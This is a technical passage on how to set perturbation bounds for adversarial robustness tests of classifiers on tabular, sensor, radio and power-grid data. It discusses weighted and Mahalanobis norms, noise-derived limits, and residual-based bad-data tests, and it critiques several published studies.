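An ℓ0 bound lets the attacker pick different sensors for every input. If the attacker controls only three particular sensors, a separate bound for each feature describes the situation better, with zero for every sensor out of reach. In network traffic, for example, *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) lists features of the traffic that flows back towards the attacker as ones the attacker cannot access. Some of them still change indirectly because they are correlated with features of the traffic the attacker sends, so a zero bound on those would be too strict.

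Setting a separate bound for each feature requires no new attack software. If the tester divides each feature's change by its own limit, the limits become a single ℓ∞ bound of 1. With limits of 0.5 °C and 0.2 mm/s, a perturbation of 0.4 °C and 0.1 mm/s becomes (0.8, 0.5), which is within the bound. The tester excludes features with a zero limit from the attack.

A weighted norm multiplies the change in each feature by a weight before measuring the total, so the same change counts for more in some features than in others. Under a weighted ℓ2 bound of ε, a feature with weight w can change by at most ε/w, and by less if other features change too.

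Counting edits, as in the malware tests, works well for discrete data when the edits are similar. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, a study of fraud and bot detection, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) object to using this count for mixed records because it ignores the differences between features. Changing the amount of a payment and changing the device that sent it would each count as one edit.

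### Correlated features

Suppose the temperatures of the pump's bearing and motor have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by one standard deviation gives readings like those from a warm day. Raising one and lowering the other by one standard deviation would give an unusual pair of readings, yet both perturbations have the same size under all four norms.

The Mahalanobis distance separates the two perturbations, with a value of 1.03 for the first and 4.47 for the second. It is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where δ is the perturbation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For uncorrelated, standardised features it equals the ℓ2 distance. It has the same value in raw, min-max and standardised units, as long as Σ and δ are in the same units, so it avoids the scaling problem described above. However, a faulty reading of 500 °C would still distort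 Σ.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the same distance to explain why attacks work. For data with normally distributed classes, it derives a classifier's vulnerability from the mismatch between the Mahalanobis distance, which reflects how the data vary, and the ℓ2 distance that limits the attacker. A change that produces an unusual combination of readings can strongly affect the classifier's output even when it is small in ℓ2 distance.

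A Mahalanobis bound suits an attacker who must keep the readings consistent with each other, perhaps because an operator or an alarm checks them. Without such a check, the attacker has no reason to preserve the correlations between readings, and the bound would exclude attacks that are possible in practice.

Ordinary correlation also captures only linear relationships. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), which attacks classifiers of particle-physics data, first required its perturbations to preserve ordinary correlations, then switched to distance correlation, which also detects non-linear dependence. All pairs of events then had to be compared again for each candidate perturbation. This took so much computation that the experiment used only 2,500 adversarial events for training and 1,000 for testing.

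### Weighting features by importance

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) consider an applicant who falsifies a loan application that an expert may read, in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. They assume that the expert checks the features that matter most to the decision, such as income, so the applicant should change features that matter less. They measure distance with a weighted ℓ2 norm, √Σ(vᵢδᵢ)², where δᵢ is the change in feature i and the weight vᵢ is proportional to the absolute correlation between that feature and the label. If income has a weight of 0.8 and the number of pets 0.1, a change of 0.1 in income counts as much as a change of 0.8 in pets.

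Their attack, LowProFool, minimises the classifier's loss for the desired label plus a multiple of this weighted size. It clips every feature to its range in the data and returns the altered record with the smallest weighted size among those that flip the prediction. This makes it a minimum-norm attack, so its success rates do not correspond to any particular ε.

They tested it on neural networks for four credit datasets, using 250 records from each. They dropped unordered categorical features and treated other discrete features as continuous. Their success rate counts every record whose prediction flips, even if the original prediction was wrong.

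| Dataset | Success: LowProFool / DeepFool | Mean ℓ2 size | Mean weighted size |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% / 99.6% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% / 99.6% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

On every dataset, DeepFool's perturbations were smaller in the ordinary ℓ2 norm, and LowProFool's were smaller in the weighted norm. This is expected, because each attack minimises the norm in which it did better. The experiment shows that an attacker can usually change these classifiers' predictions while relying on features that correlate weakly with the label. It doesn't show that a loan officer would miss the changes, because it measured perceptibility only by the weighted norm.

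Ballet and colleagues also compared the perturbations with the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour in the data, a useful check on any bound. On the Default Credit Card data, the average weighted perturbation was 5.9% of the average distance. On the Australian data, it was almost four times the average distance, so a typical altered record was farther from the original than another customer's real record.

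### Deriving the limits from the data

Erdemir and colleagues replace the usual condition ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix that the tester chooses. A diagonal Ω gives a weighted norm, and another choice gives the Mahalanobis distance.

Erdemir and colleagues weight features in the opposite direction from LowProFool. They use the inverse of each feature's correlation with the label, or of its Shapley value (an estimate of its contribution to the prediction), so important features may change more. If two features have correlations of 0.8 and 0.2, LowProFool penalises a change to the first four times as heavily, whereas Erdemir and colleagues let it move four times as far. In LowProFool, Ballet and colleagues describe an attacker avoiding scrutiny, while Erdemir and colleagues want a defence against changes that affect the output. Describing a bound only as "weighted by importance"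 therefore leaves out whether important features may change more or less than others.

Erdemir and colleagues used these limits for adversarial training and then tested the models against attacks from other work. To compare limits of different shapes, they chose each ε so that the average ℓ2 size of the training perturbations was about the same. The table gives the share of attacked inputs that the models still classified correctly. The Mahalanobis versions here use the covariance of the class the attacker imitates, such as harmless files.

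| Test and average ℓ2 size in training | No adversarial training | Equal limits | Mahalanobis limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware, 6.7 | 73% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| Windows malware, 25 | 73% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| PDF malware, 1 | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Credit risk, 0.3 | 60% | 66.4% | 69.0% |
| Twitter spam, 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 67.9% |
| Twitter spam, 0.7 | 17.5% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

The Mahalanobis limits usually helped by a few percentage points. The paper claims that non-uniform limits won at every size in the spam test, but they did not in the last row. The credit result, against 155 records altered by LowProFool, is weak evidence because the undefended model's clean accuracy was only 69.7%. A model that approved everyone would do about as well, since 70% of applicants in that dataset are good risks.

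For Windows malware, knowing which features the attacks altered helped more than statistics did. Erdemir and colleagues also trained a model with perturbations only in the three groups of features that the attacks were known to alter. It detected 92.0% of the attacked files when the training perturbations had size 6.7, and 95.8% when they had size 25. A tester who knows which features an attacker can alter should probably use that knowledge first when setting the limits.

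They also tried to certify the spam classifiers by proving that no perturbation within the bound changes the label. For the model trained with equal limits, the proof succeeded for 34.7% of spam accounts at ε = 0.3 with the ordinary norm and for 80.2% with the Mahalanobis distance. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the bound, not from greater robustness.

*On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) searched for the largest separate limits that it could certify for each input. For one image of a handwritten digit and a robustly trained model, the largest equal limit was 0.057, while the separate limits had a geometric mean of 0.146. These limits describe what the classifier withstands, so they can't serve as the bound of a test, which has to describe what the attacker can do.

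### What later work kept and rejected

A 2024 study by He and colleagues retested LowProFool on two medical datasets and three models. It succeeded about as often as DeepFool, with rates from 73% to 98% of all attacked records. But its perturbations were larger in five of the six combinations of dataset and model, by both ℓ2 and Mahalanobis distance. In two example records from the diabetes data, LowProFool raised glucose from below 90 to 199, and in one of them it raised the body mass index to 67.1. These were the two most important features for that model. A weight penalizes changes to an important feature but doesn't rule them out, so a tester who wants to exclude such values needs a hard limit on each feature.

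Kireev and colleagues also count some changes for more than others, but they replace the distance with the attacker's cost because they reject imperceptibility as the reason for doing so. A fraudster may not care whether a change from $200 to $2,000 is noticeable, as long as the payment goes through and the change is affordable. Kireev and colleagues treat Ballet and colleagues' weights as a special case that does not guarantee feasible records. They also criticise separate limits per feature, because an attacker who pushes twenty features to their limits may have to pay for all twenty changes. A weighted ℓ1 norm can represent this total cost if each weight is a price per unit of change.

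More recent tests of models for tabular data mostly don't use LowProFool. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses two newer attacks, CAPGD and CAA, which accept explicit rules about feasible records, and treats them as subsuming the earlier methods. *TabAttackBench* describes LowProFool but doesn't run it. It measures standardised changes and Mahalanobis distances only after the attack, to see how many altered records have become outliers. This keeps the bound simple, but a record can count as a success even if the later check marks it as an outlier.

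## Setting the bound from sensor noise

Sensor readings are slightly wrong even when nobody tampers with them. If a pump's temperature readings vary by 0.2 °C during steady running, a deliberate change of 0.2 °C looks like ordinary noise. A classifier that gives a different answer after a change this small is unreliable, whether or not there is an attacker. The size of the noise is therefore a sensible starting point for the bound, and a tester can measure it.

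### From a recording to a bound

The tester first records sensor readings while the system runs normally and its true state is as steady as possible. The tester should take these readings at the point where the bound will apply, usually before any averaging or rescaling. If the true value still moves, the tester can use the differences between successive readings. If the noise is independent between readings, the standard deviation of these differences is √2 times that of the noise, so a standard deviation of 0.14 °C in the differences indicates noise of about 0.1 °C. Taking differences also removes slow drift, so the tester needs a separate limit for drift, perhaps from calibration records.

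The tester next estimates the noise of each channel separately, because a vibration sensor's noise can't be used to predict a thermometer's. Some disturbances, such as a fluctuating supply voltage, affect several channels together, so the tester also has to separate shared noise from independent noise. Suppose two temperature channels each have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and the correlation between their noise is 0.64. If the shared disturbance affects both equally, it accounts for 64% of the variance in each channel. The standard deviation is then 0.08 °C for the shared noise and 0.06 °C for each channel's independent noise.

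Shared noise can do much more or much less damage than independent noise, depending on the classifier. The pump classifier adds up 25 equally weighted features, so shared noise moves its score five times as much as independent noise of the same size. In a classifier that used only the difference between two channels, shared noise would cancel.

The tester then multiplies the noise estimate by a coverage multiple, which determines how much of the ordinary noise falls within the bound. For normally distributed noise, three standard deviations cover 99.7% of single readings. But the chance that all 600 independent readings in a window stay within three standard deviations is only about 20%, and covering 99% of such windows takes a multiple of about 4.3. If the noise has occasional large spikes, a high percentile of the recorded noise is safer than a multiple of the standard deviation.

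With a multiple of 3, the two temperature channels get a shared bound of 0.24 °C and an independent bound of 0.18 °C. Together these allow a change of up to 0.42 °C on one channel, compared with 0.3 °C under a single bound, but the two channels can move apart by only 0.36 °C instead of 0.6 °C.

The last step is to test fractions and multiples of the resulting bound, because the noise estimate is uncertain and the model that looks best at one bound may not be the best at another. If the noise on each of the pump's 25 features has a standard deviation of 0.025 standardised units (0.1 °C for the temperature), an ℓ∞ bound of three standard deviations is 0.075.

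| Multiple of the noise-based bound | ε | Robust error of the pump classifier |
|---|---|---|
| half | 0.0375 | 3.5% |
| one | 0.075 | 5.2% |
| two | 0.15 | 10.6% |
| four | 0.3 | 30.9% |

The 5.2% does not predict how often noise will cause an error, because independent noise of this size mostly cancels in the sum. It moves the score by about 0.025 and leaves the clean error almost unchanged, while an attacker at the bound moves the score by 0.375, fifteen times as much. To measure the effect of ordinary noise, an engineer should run the classifier on noisy recordings.

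A bound based on sensor noise assumes that the attacker wants each altered reading to look ordinary. Someone who controls a sensor could make larger changes. Where an alarm system checks the readings, as with the residual tests that grid operators run, it may be better to set the bound by allowing only changes that pass the check.

### The collimator classifier at CERN

In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) use noise to set the bounds for a classifier used at the Large Hadron Collider. A crystal collimator is a bent crystal that steers stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. It works only within a narrow range of angles, so operators rotate it while two monitors record particle losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. At the right angle, an effect called channelling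 occurs, and losses near the crystal usually fall while losses at the absorber peak sharply.

A convolutional neural network classifies successive windows of the two-channel recording as "channeling", "no channeling" or "partial well", a weaker effect at a wrong angle. The operators may stop at a poor angle if the network reports channeling too early, and they may have to repeat the scan if it misses the right angle. The perturbations in the study represent background radiation, beam fluctuations and electronic noise rather than changes made by a human attacker. The attack searches for the worst combination of these noise sources.

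The electronic noise is roughly independent between the monitors, but a fluctuation of the beam affects both. Fink and colleagues therefore split the perturbation of channel c at time t into two parts:

δ(t,c) = σ(c) × [ε_shared × u(t) + ε_own × v(t,c)].

Here σ(c) is the standard deviation of channel c within the window, and the attack can set each u and v anywhere between −1 and 1. Both channels share the same u, but each has its own v. In the main test, ε_shared was 0.10 and ε_own was 0.02. If the standard deviations in a window were 2 units near the crystal and 10 at the absorber, the shared part could move the two readings by up to 0.2 and 1 units respectively, and the independent part could move them by up to 0.04 and 0.2.

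This split rules out some damaging perturbations. To imitate channelling, a perturbation must lower one channel and raise the other, but the shared part moves both in the same direction. At any moment, the changes to the two channels can differ by at most 0.04 standard deviations. A single bound of 0.12, the sum of the two parts, would let them differ by up to 0.24.

Fink and colleagues chose the values after analysing noise in normal recordings and call them a conservative upper bound on plausible fluctuations. They do not give the measured noise or the coverage multiple, so readers can't check this. The bound also scales with the window's standard deviation, so it grows when the window contains a large peak, while noise from the electronics probably stays about the same. A bound of 0.12 window standard deviations covers three noise standard deviations only if the window's standard deviation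 is at least 25 times the noise's. In a flat window that contains only noise, the bound is 12% of the noise's standard deviation. Scaling the bound this way suits beam fluctuations better, if they grow with the signal.

### Why the attack has to start from the raw signal

Before a window enters the network, the software subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then adds zeros at the start until the window has 630 positions. Attack tools normally perturb the network's inputs, which here would be the normalised values.

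Such an attack produces many inputs that could never occur. After normalisation, every channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever the raw signal was. If the attack raises the last value of the normalised window (−1, −1, 1, 1) to 1.1, the mean becomes 0.025, and no raw signal can produce that window. Fink and colleagues prove that any ℓ∞ bound on normalised data, however small, allows some infeasible windows like this. The attack could also alter the padding, where the software always writes zeros.

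Correcting the window after the attack may undo it. For example, if the attack raises every normalised value by 0.1, normalising the window again subtracts the whole change.

Fink and colleagues instead placed the noise model and the preprocessing in front of the network as an extra layer. The layer computes the perturbation from u and v, adds it to the raw window, normalises the result, keeps the padding at zero and passes the window to the network. Each step has a gradient, so standard tools can run projected gradient descent on u and v with an ordinary ℓ∞ bound of 1.

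Fink and colleagues measured the difference on 296 test windows, using the attack toolkits Foolbox and ART. The naive attack perturbed the normalised windows, including their padding, with a single bound of 0.12. Foolbox reported a robust accuracy of 0.095, corresponding to 268 apparent successes. When the researchers ran the altered windows through the real pipeline and checked them against the limits, only 69 successes remained and robust accuracy rose to 0.767.

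The attack with the extra layer gave a robust accuracy of 0.794 in Foolbox, both before and after the check. Unexpectedly, the naive attack ended up slightly lower, probably because the check covered the padding and each channel's total limit but not the requirement that most of the perturbation be shared. A further test supports this explanation. The attack in that test handled normalisation and padding but kept the single bound, and the check did not change its robust accuracy of 0.669.

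Two tests in ART show that checking the results afterwards cannot correct an attack that models the pipeline incorrectly. With the full pipeline, ART gave 0.838. When the attack treated the window's mean and standard deviation as fixed, ART gave 0.777 before the check and 0.868 after it. When the attack ignored the padding, ART gave 0.716 before the check and 0.919 after it. The values before the check were too low because they included impossible windows. The check removed those windows but left the values too high, because the attack had searched among changes that the pipeline rejects and so missed feasible ones.

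The two toolkits' results also differed for the full pipeline, by 13 windows, even though the bound and attack settings were the same. Foolbox found more successes, so 0.794 is the better estimate.

### How the classifier performed as the bound grew

Fink and colleagues repeated the test at half and twice the main bound. They also fine-tuned the network on attacked windows and tested it again.

| Shared / own bound | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
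|---|---|---|
| no attack (clean accuracy) | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20 / 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 |

The first doubling of the bound lowers the original network's robust accuracy by 8 percentage points and the second by 40, so the main bound lies just below a steep part of the curve. If the true noise is twice the estimate, an attack at the corrected bound changes the prediction for 61% of the windows instead of 21%.

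Fine-tuning helped most at the largest bound, where it added 18.6 points. It raised clean accuracy by one window out of 296. After fine-tuning, the attack still changed the prediction for 14% of windows at the main bound. Fink and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous alignment remains difficult.

Their robust accuracy is the share of windows for which the attack finds no change of prediction, including windows the network already misclassified. With no perturbation it would be 1, but the first row of the table gives 0.939, so that row measures something different from the others. The original network misclassified 18 of the 296 windows without an attack. Its robust accuracy under the usual definition is therefore between 0.733 and 0.794 at the main bound, and the attack success rate is between 15% and 22%, depending on how many of those 18 predictions the attack changed.

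In operation, one misclassified window may not matter, because operators judge the probabilities over a run of overlapping windows. Each reading appears in many windows with the same noise, but a test that perturbs every window separately could give that reading different values in different windows. Fink and colleagues therefore also applied a single perturbation to a whole recording, within the main bound. It changed the prediction from "channeling" to "partial well" across the targeted run of windows. They demonstrated this on one recording, so the result shows that lasting errors are possible but not how common they are.

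### Noise ratios in radio

Radio engineers usually measure noise by its power, and they can state a bound the same way. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, proposed two ratios for this. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the noise. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) divides by the power of the signal instead. If SNR is the usual signal-to-noise ratio, then

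PNR = PSR × SNR, or in decibels, PNR = PSR + SNR.

A PSR alone therefore does not show whether the noise would hide a perturbation. At a PSR of −10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the noise's power if the SNR is 0 dB, the same power if the SNR is 10 dB, and about six times the power if the SNR is 18 dB. A report that gives the PSR should also include the SNR.

Sadeghi and Larsson called a perturbation quasi-imperceptible if its perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is at most 1, or 0 dB. They attacked a neural network that recognises a signal's modulation, the method by which a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave. The network took 256 numbers per signal and chose among 11 modulation types. When the perturbation was about as strong as the noise, the attack caused an error on every signal at all three signal-to-noise ratios tested. Even perturbations far weaker than the noise lowered accuracy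 considerably. The network is an early one, so the result is a poor guide to current classifiers, but later papers have kept the ratios.

Another test in the paper compared a universal perturbation, a single pattern designed to work on many signals, with random noise of equal power. At a PSR of −10 dB, the perturbation halved the network's accuracy and did much more damage than the noise. A limit on power, like a limit on each reading, still lets the attacker choose the pattern.

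To run an attack at a given PNR, the tester has to convert it into an ℓ2 bound. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, use

ε = √(PNR × ‖x‖₂² / (SNR + 1)),

with both ratios as plain numbers, not decibels. The recorded signal x already contains noise, so its energy is SNR + 1 times the energy of the noise. Dividing by SNR + 1 leaves the noise energy, and multiplying by the PNR gives the energy allowed to the perturbation. At an SNR of 10 dB, which is a ratio of 10, a perturbation as strong as the noise has a length of √(1/11), or 30%, of the recorded signal's. This is small only in comparison with the noise.

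An ℓ∞ bound of three noise standard deviations is generous, because an attacker who moves every reading by the full amount adds a perturbation with nine times the noise's power. By the formula, that is a PNR of 9.5 dB.

*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) tests a defence that can refuse to label a signal. At a PNR of 0 dB, its accuracy was almost 20% higher than the undefended network's. Accuracy in such tests can depend on how refusals are scored. Zhang and colleagues, who tested a similar defence, count a refusal as correct when the signal is under attack and as an error when it isn't. Under this rule, a system that refused every signal would score 100% under attack, so a report of the accuracy must also give the refusal rate on clean signals. Zhang and colleagues set that rate at 10% of the clean signals the system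 would otherwise label correctly.

### The bound at the transmitter and at the receiver

A radio attacker can change the receiver's input only by transmitting a signal, which fades and shifts in phase on the way. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) limits the power at the attacker's transmitter and models what arrives. If the attacker sends δ, the receiver gets Hδ, where H multiplies each sample by a complex number that changes its strength and phase. If the path shifts the phase by half a cycle, δ arrives as −δ and may push the signal away from the decision boundary instead of across it.

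In their simulation, distance alone reduces the perturbation's amplitude to about 0.002 of its transmitted value and its power to about 0.000004, a loss of 54 dB. For the perturbation to arrive as strong as the noise, the attacker would have to transmit it at about 250,000 times the noise's power. Random fading and obstacles change this figure further. A limit of 0 dB at the receiver therefore allows the attacker far more transmit power than a limit of 0 dB at the transmitter.

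The change in phase matters as well. When Kim and colleagues used Sadeghi and Larsson's attack without correcting for the path, accuracy at low PNR stayed close to that with no attack. Dividing the planned perturbation by the path's effect ensures that the planned pattern arrives, but wastes power on the samples that fade most. Multiplying by the complex conjugate of the path's effect worked better. This also corrects the phase, but concentrates power on the samples that fade least.

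*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) sets its bound by perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) and adds the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas. The paper calls this an abstraction, because the path from a real jammer to the receiver restricts which perturbations can arrive and may also let the receiver estimate that path. A bound at the receiver is suitable for measuring the classifier's sensitivity. To judge what a jammer with a given transmitter could achieve, the tester needs a bound at the transmitter and a model of the path.

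The distinction also applies outside radio. An attacker could disturb the pump's temperature sensor by heating the pipe next to it, and the bound could limit either the heat applied or the change in the reading.

### Checking a bound against a measurement standard

A tester without recordings can take the noise level from a sensor's specification or an industry standard. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this in *QSTAformer* for a classifier that predicts whether the voltage in a simulated 39-node power grid will recover in the seconds after a fault. The attack alters voltage magnitudes from phasor measurement units (PMUs), devices that report the size and phase of the voltage at synchronised times. The bounds are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 per unit, where 1 per unit is the nominal voltage. Li and colleagues state that these levels fall within the typical noise and error specified in the IEEE C37.118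 standard.

The standard limits the total vector error to 1% in steady conditions. A phasor is an arrow whose length is the voltage's magnitude and whose direction is its phase. The total vector error is the length of the difference between the measured and true arrows, divided by the length of the true one. This combines magnitude and phase in a single limit, according to the industry magazine PAC World. The magnitude can be wrong by up to 1% if the phase is exactly right, but by only about 0.85% if the phase is wrong by 0.3 degrees.

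| Bound (per unit) | Error at nominal voltage | Error at 0.7 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 0.03 | 3% | 4.3% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 7.1% |

At nominal voltage, the smallest bound just meets the steady-state limit, and the other two are three and five times the limit. At 0.7 per unit, a voltage relevant to this classifier, even the smallest bound exceeds the limit.

The steady-state limit may not be the right comparison for readings taken during a fault. C37.118.1 (IEEE, 2011) sets requirements for both steady-state and dynamic conditions, and IEEE now lists it as superseded by 60255-118-1-2018. Li and colleagues don't say which edition or limit they mean. Their claim is therefore unsupported for 0.03 and 0.05, unless they can cite a dynamic requirement that allows errors that large.

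The permitted error can also be much larger than typical noise. A well-calibrated PMU can keep the total vector error as low as 0.01% in static tests, a hundredth of the limit. But the transformers that feed the PMU add their own errors, so a larger bound could be right for a particular substation. The tester would have to measure those errors or cite the transformers' specifications.

Li and colleagues report that the original model's accuracy collapses as the perturbation grows, but a bound of 0.05 exceeds the standard, so a collapse at that bound is weak evidence about errors within the standard. Their adversarially trained model kept its accuracy above 95% under strong perturbations. That result also holds within the standard, since a model that withstands a larger bound also withstands a smaller one.

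### The largest sensible bound

Sensor noise suggests a lower limit for a useful bound, and the upper limit depends on how far apart the classes are. A large enough perturbation can turn a faulty pump's readings into those of a normal pump. The true label is still "faulty", but no classifier that sees only the readings could label both pumps correctly.

Risse and colleagues estimate this size with the inter-class distance, the distance from a data point to the nearest point of a different class. One of their datasets, Human Activity Recognition (HAR), contains motion data from smartphones. They used 2,947 samples from six activities. Each sample has 561 features scaled between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ inter-class distances ranged from 0.26 to 0.87.

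At a bound of 0.26, an attacker can therefore turn at least one sample exactly into a sample of another activity. Any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness from half that distance, not from 0.26 as Risse and colleagues say. The point midway between the two samples is 0.13 from each, and the classifier can give it only one label, which is wrong for one of the two samples. So no classifier can be perfectly robust on this dataset at ε = 0.13.

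One such pair makes only one error in 2,947 unavoidable, about 0.03%. Unavoidable errors begin at the smallest distance, but the tester needs the whole distribution to see how quickly they accumulate. The smallest distance also differs between datasets, from 0.88 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 0.07 for German traffic signs. Risse and colleagues consider robustness at 0.3 reasonable to expect for the digits but impossible for the signs.

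These distances are probably too large to serve as safe limits. In a small sample, the closest pair of different classes may be far apart because nobody recorded the cases in between, and adding recordings can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. With 561 features, even two recordings of the same activity can be far apart. A person might switch activities with a change in the features much smaller than 0.26. The tester should keep the bound well below the inter-class distance and ask someone who knows the system whether a change smaller than that distance could alter the true class.

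For the pump, the average normal and average faulty readings differ by 0.8 standard deviations on every feature. An ℓ∞ bound of 0.4 lets an attacker move both to the same midpoint, and the robust error at that bound is 50%. The noise-based bound of 0.075 is well below this, so the engineer can also test at two or three times the noise. If the sensors were five times as noisy, the bound would be 0.375, and the worst-case noise alone could almost erase the difference between an average normal pump and an average faulty one. The engineer should then get better sensors or average more readings, since a smaller bound would only hide the problem.

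## Setting the bound from physical laws and alarms

A bound based on sensor noise limits each reading separately, but readings from one system often have to agree with each other. For example, the power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out, apart from small losses. Grid operators run an automatic check that can detect when an attacker raises one reading and leaves the others alone. A small change to one meter can trip this alarm while a much larger, coordinated change to several meters passes, so a norm is the wrong limit to use alone.

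### How the residual test works

Grid operators can't measure everything they need to know, so they use state estimation, which combines the noisy readings with a model of the grid to find the grid's most likely condition. The measurements, z, are meter readings such as power flows and voltages. The state, x, is a smaller set of quantities that determines all the others, usually the size and phase angle of the voltage at each bus (a point where lines meet). The model predicts the readings h(x) from the state, and the actual readings differ from these by the noise e:

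z = h(x) + e.

The estimator picks the state x̂ whose predicted readings fit the actual ones best. The residual, r = z − h(x̂), is what remains unexplained. Afrin and Ardakanian (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems*, describe the usual test for bad data. It divides each meter's residual by the standard deviation of that meter's noise, squares the results and adds them up:

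J = Σ(rᵢ/σᵢ)².

If the only errors in the readings are normally distributed noise, J follows a chi-square distribution (the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables) with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measurements and n is the number of state variables. The alarm sounds if J exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets to give a chosen rate of false alarms, as Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) explain in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*. In a 95% test, 5% of unaltered sets of readings set off the alarm.

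### Three meters on one voltage

Suppose three meters measure the same voltage, and each has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per unit. With three measurements and one state variable, the test has two degrees of freedom, so the 95% threshold for J is 5.99. The best estimate of the voltage is the average of the three readings.

Ignoring noise for the moment, an attacker who raises one reading by 0.03 raises the average by 0.01. The residuals are 0.02, −0.01 and −0.01, and J is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, just over the threshold. A change to one meter therefore trips the alarm at about 0.03 per unit. Other changes with the same ℓ∞ size give very different results:

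| Change to the three readings | Change in the estimate | Residuals | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.02, −0.01, −0.01 | 6 |
| 0.03, 0.03, 0 | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, −0.02 | 6 |
| 0.03, −0.03, 0 | 0 | 0.03, −0.03, 0 | 18 |
| 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

An equal change to all three meters leaves no residual and would leave none at 0.3 either. The third change does not affect the estimate but produces the largest J.

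J depends only on how much the three changes differ from their average. The alarm does not trigger if √Σ(δᵢ − δ̄)² is at most 0.0245, where δ̄ is the average change. The undetected changes therefore fill an infinite cylinder around the line on which all three changes are equal. A norm bound instead allows a ball, which contains every perturbation up to a certain size. The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the cylinder has a bound of 0.015. This ball excludes an equal change of 0.1 to all three meters, even though the alarm would miss it. Raising the bound to 0.1 includes that change, but also many that the alarm would catch.

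The limit also depends on which meters the attacker can alter. An attacker with access to one meter can shift the estimate by 0.01 without tripping the alarm, and one with access to two can shift it by 0.02. If the attacker can alter all three, the residual test sets no limit. If the operator adds a fourth meter that the attacker can't reach, the threshold becomes 7.81 and an equal change to the other three trips the alarm at about 0.032. A report therefore needs to give both the size of the change and the meters the attacker can alter. If the attacker can alter every meter, the tester needs another limit, such as the voltage that would set off a separate over-voltage alarm.

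Noise makes the limit less sharp. A change of 0.03 to one meter trips the alarm about 58% of the time. If the change lasts for five sets of readings with independent noise, the chance of at least one alarm is about 99%, compared with 23% for five unaltered sets. The tester should run the alarm on each altered input with its noise included, and count an attack as successful only if the classifier errs and the alarm does not trip. Inputs that trip the alarm before the attack should be counted separately.

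### From three meters to a whole grid

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 14-bus grid with 72 measurements and 27 state variables, so the test has 45 degrees of freedom and a 99% threshold of about 70. Noise alone gives an average J of 45, so a change has to add about 25 to J to reach the threshold.

With three meters, 2/3 of the squared change to one meter remained in the residual. With 72 equally noisy meters, the average share is 45/72, so a change to one typical meter must reach about 6.3 noise standard deviations before J reaches the threshold on average. If an attack instead moves all 72 readings by ε, up or down at random, an ε of about 0.75 standard deviations is enough. A random pattern of three standard deviations, the ℓ∞ bound that looked reasonable for a single channel in the previous section, would raise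 J to about 450.

Hoque and colleagues run a second test, which flags any meter whose residual exceeds three times that residual's standard deviation. Ignoring noise, this test catches a change to one typical meter once the change reaches about 3.8 noise standard deviations, which is much smaller than the change the chi-square test can catch. The tester therefore needs to know which tests the operator runs.

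Neither test catches a change that turns the readings into those of another possible state of the grid, as the equal change to three meters did. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) introduced this kind of attack in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. In a linear simulation by Hoque and colleagues, such an attack changed the residual by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error, while noise alone produced a residual of about 0.004, so a stricter threshold would not help. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) attributes this failure to the geometry of the measurements, so it affects every test based on residuals.

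The set of undetected changes depends on the model inside the estimator. A change that fits the simplified linear model of a grid generally leaves a residual in the full nonlinear one, so the tester should use the same estimator as the operator. The set also changes when the grid does. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor propose that operators periodically adjust the electrical properties of some lines, so that an attacker's knowledge of the grid goes out of date. In their simulations, this defence combined with a changing pool of neural networks detected attacks with an accuracy above 99%. A tester who measures success against one fixed model of the grid can't apply the result to a grid that uses this defence.

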